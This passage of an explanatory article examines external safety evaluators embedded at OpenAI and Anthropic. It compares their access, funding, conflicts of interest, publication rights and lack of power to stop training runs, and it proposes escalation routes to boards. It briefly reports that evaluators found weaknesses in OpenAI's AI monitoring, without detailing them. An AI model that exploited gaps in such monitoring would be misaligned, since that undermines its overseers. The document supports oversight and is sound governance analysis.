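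OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable, because a new evaluator could leak something by accident and it is easier to widen access later than to undo a leak.

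A short visit limits what anyone can find. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

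Evaluators can also publish too soon. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication would help attackers. But the delay should have a fixed end, because a company that can postpone a report until it has fixed the fault could postpone an inconvenient one indefinitely.

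### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic picked Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test the models and their safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

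Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to sell Claude-based services to large companies, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain this to its own customers.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture would fail this test, though it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, since $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year and Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. Approving an unsafe model would also damage its reputation with thousands of other clients.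 But the executives who manage the Anthropic partnership have more at stake than the company as a whole, and they may have some influence over Faculty.

METR funds its own work and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds loopholes in the conflict-of-interest rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. For example, the rules do not cover a job offer that an evaluator is still considering or a donor's undisclosed stake in an AI company. They also cannot remove an evaluator's fear that a company will not invite it back after a harsh report.

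That fear would affect even an evaluator with no financial ties, because nobody can assess an AI company's internal work unless the company lets them in. A legal right of entry for evaluators would remove the fear, and a multi-year contract that the company could not end because of an unwelcome finding would reduce it.

| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Right to publish | Power to halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
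| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own | Needs no approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can criticise | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR at first | Anthropic and Accenture | More limited than METR's | None |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Its own | After OpenAI has had time to fix faults | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | None |
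| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Unclear | Nothing about models used only internally | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | Unclear | General findings; the main audience is OpenAI | None |

### Knowledge without power

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer make that decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes it, subject to the board. The members of bodies with the authority to overrule these executives, such as OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust, work part-time and rely largely on what the company tells them.

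Evaluators might not want a veto. If METR could block a model, Anthropic would have a reason to be careful about what it told METR, and METR would share the blame for every model it approved. An evaluator with a veto might also use it too readily, as the earlier example of five reviewers showed. Publishing findings is a milder power, but it works slowly. A report published three months after a dangerous training run may embarrass the company into changing the next run.

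GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising urgent findings. One such route could let METR staff who thought a training run at OpenAI was unsafe take their evidence straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee would have to decide within a few days whether to stop the run and give its reasons in writing. Its known authority is over releases, so OpenAI would have to extend it to training. The evaluators would not need a veto, and the directors would no longer depend on the chief executive to tell them about such concerns.
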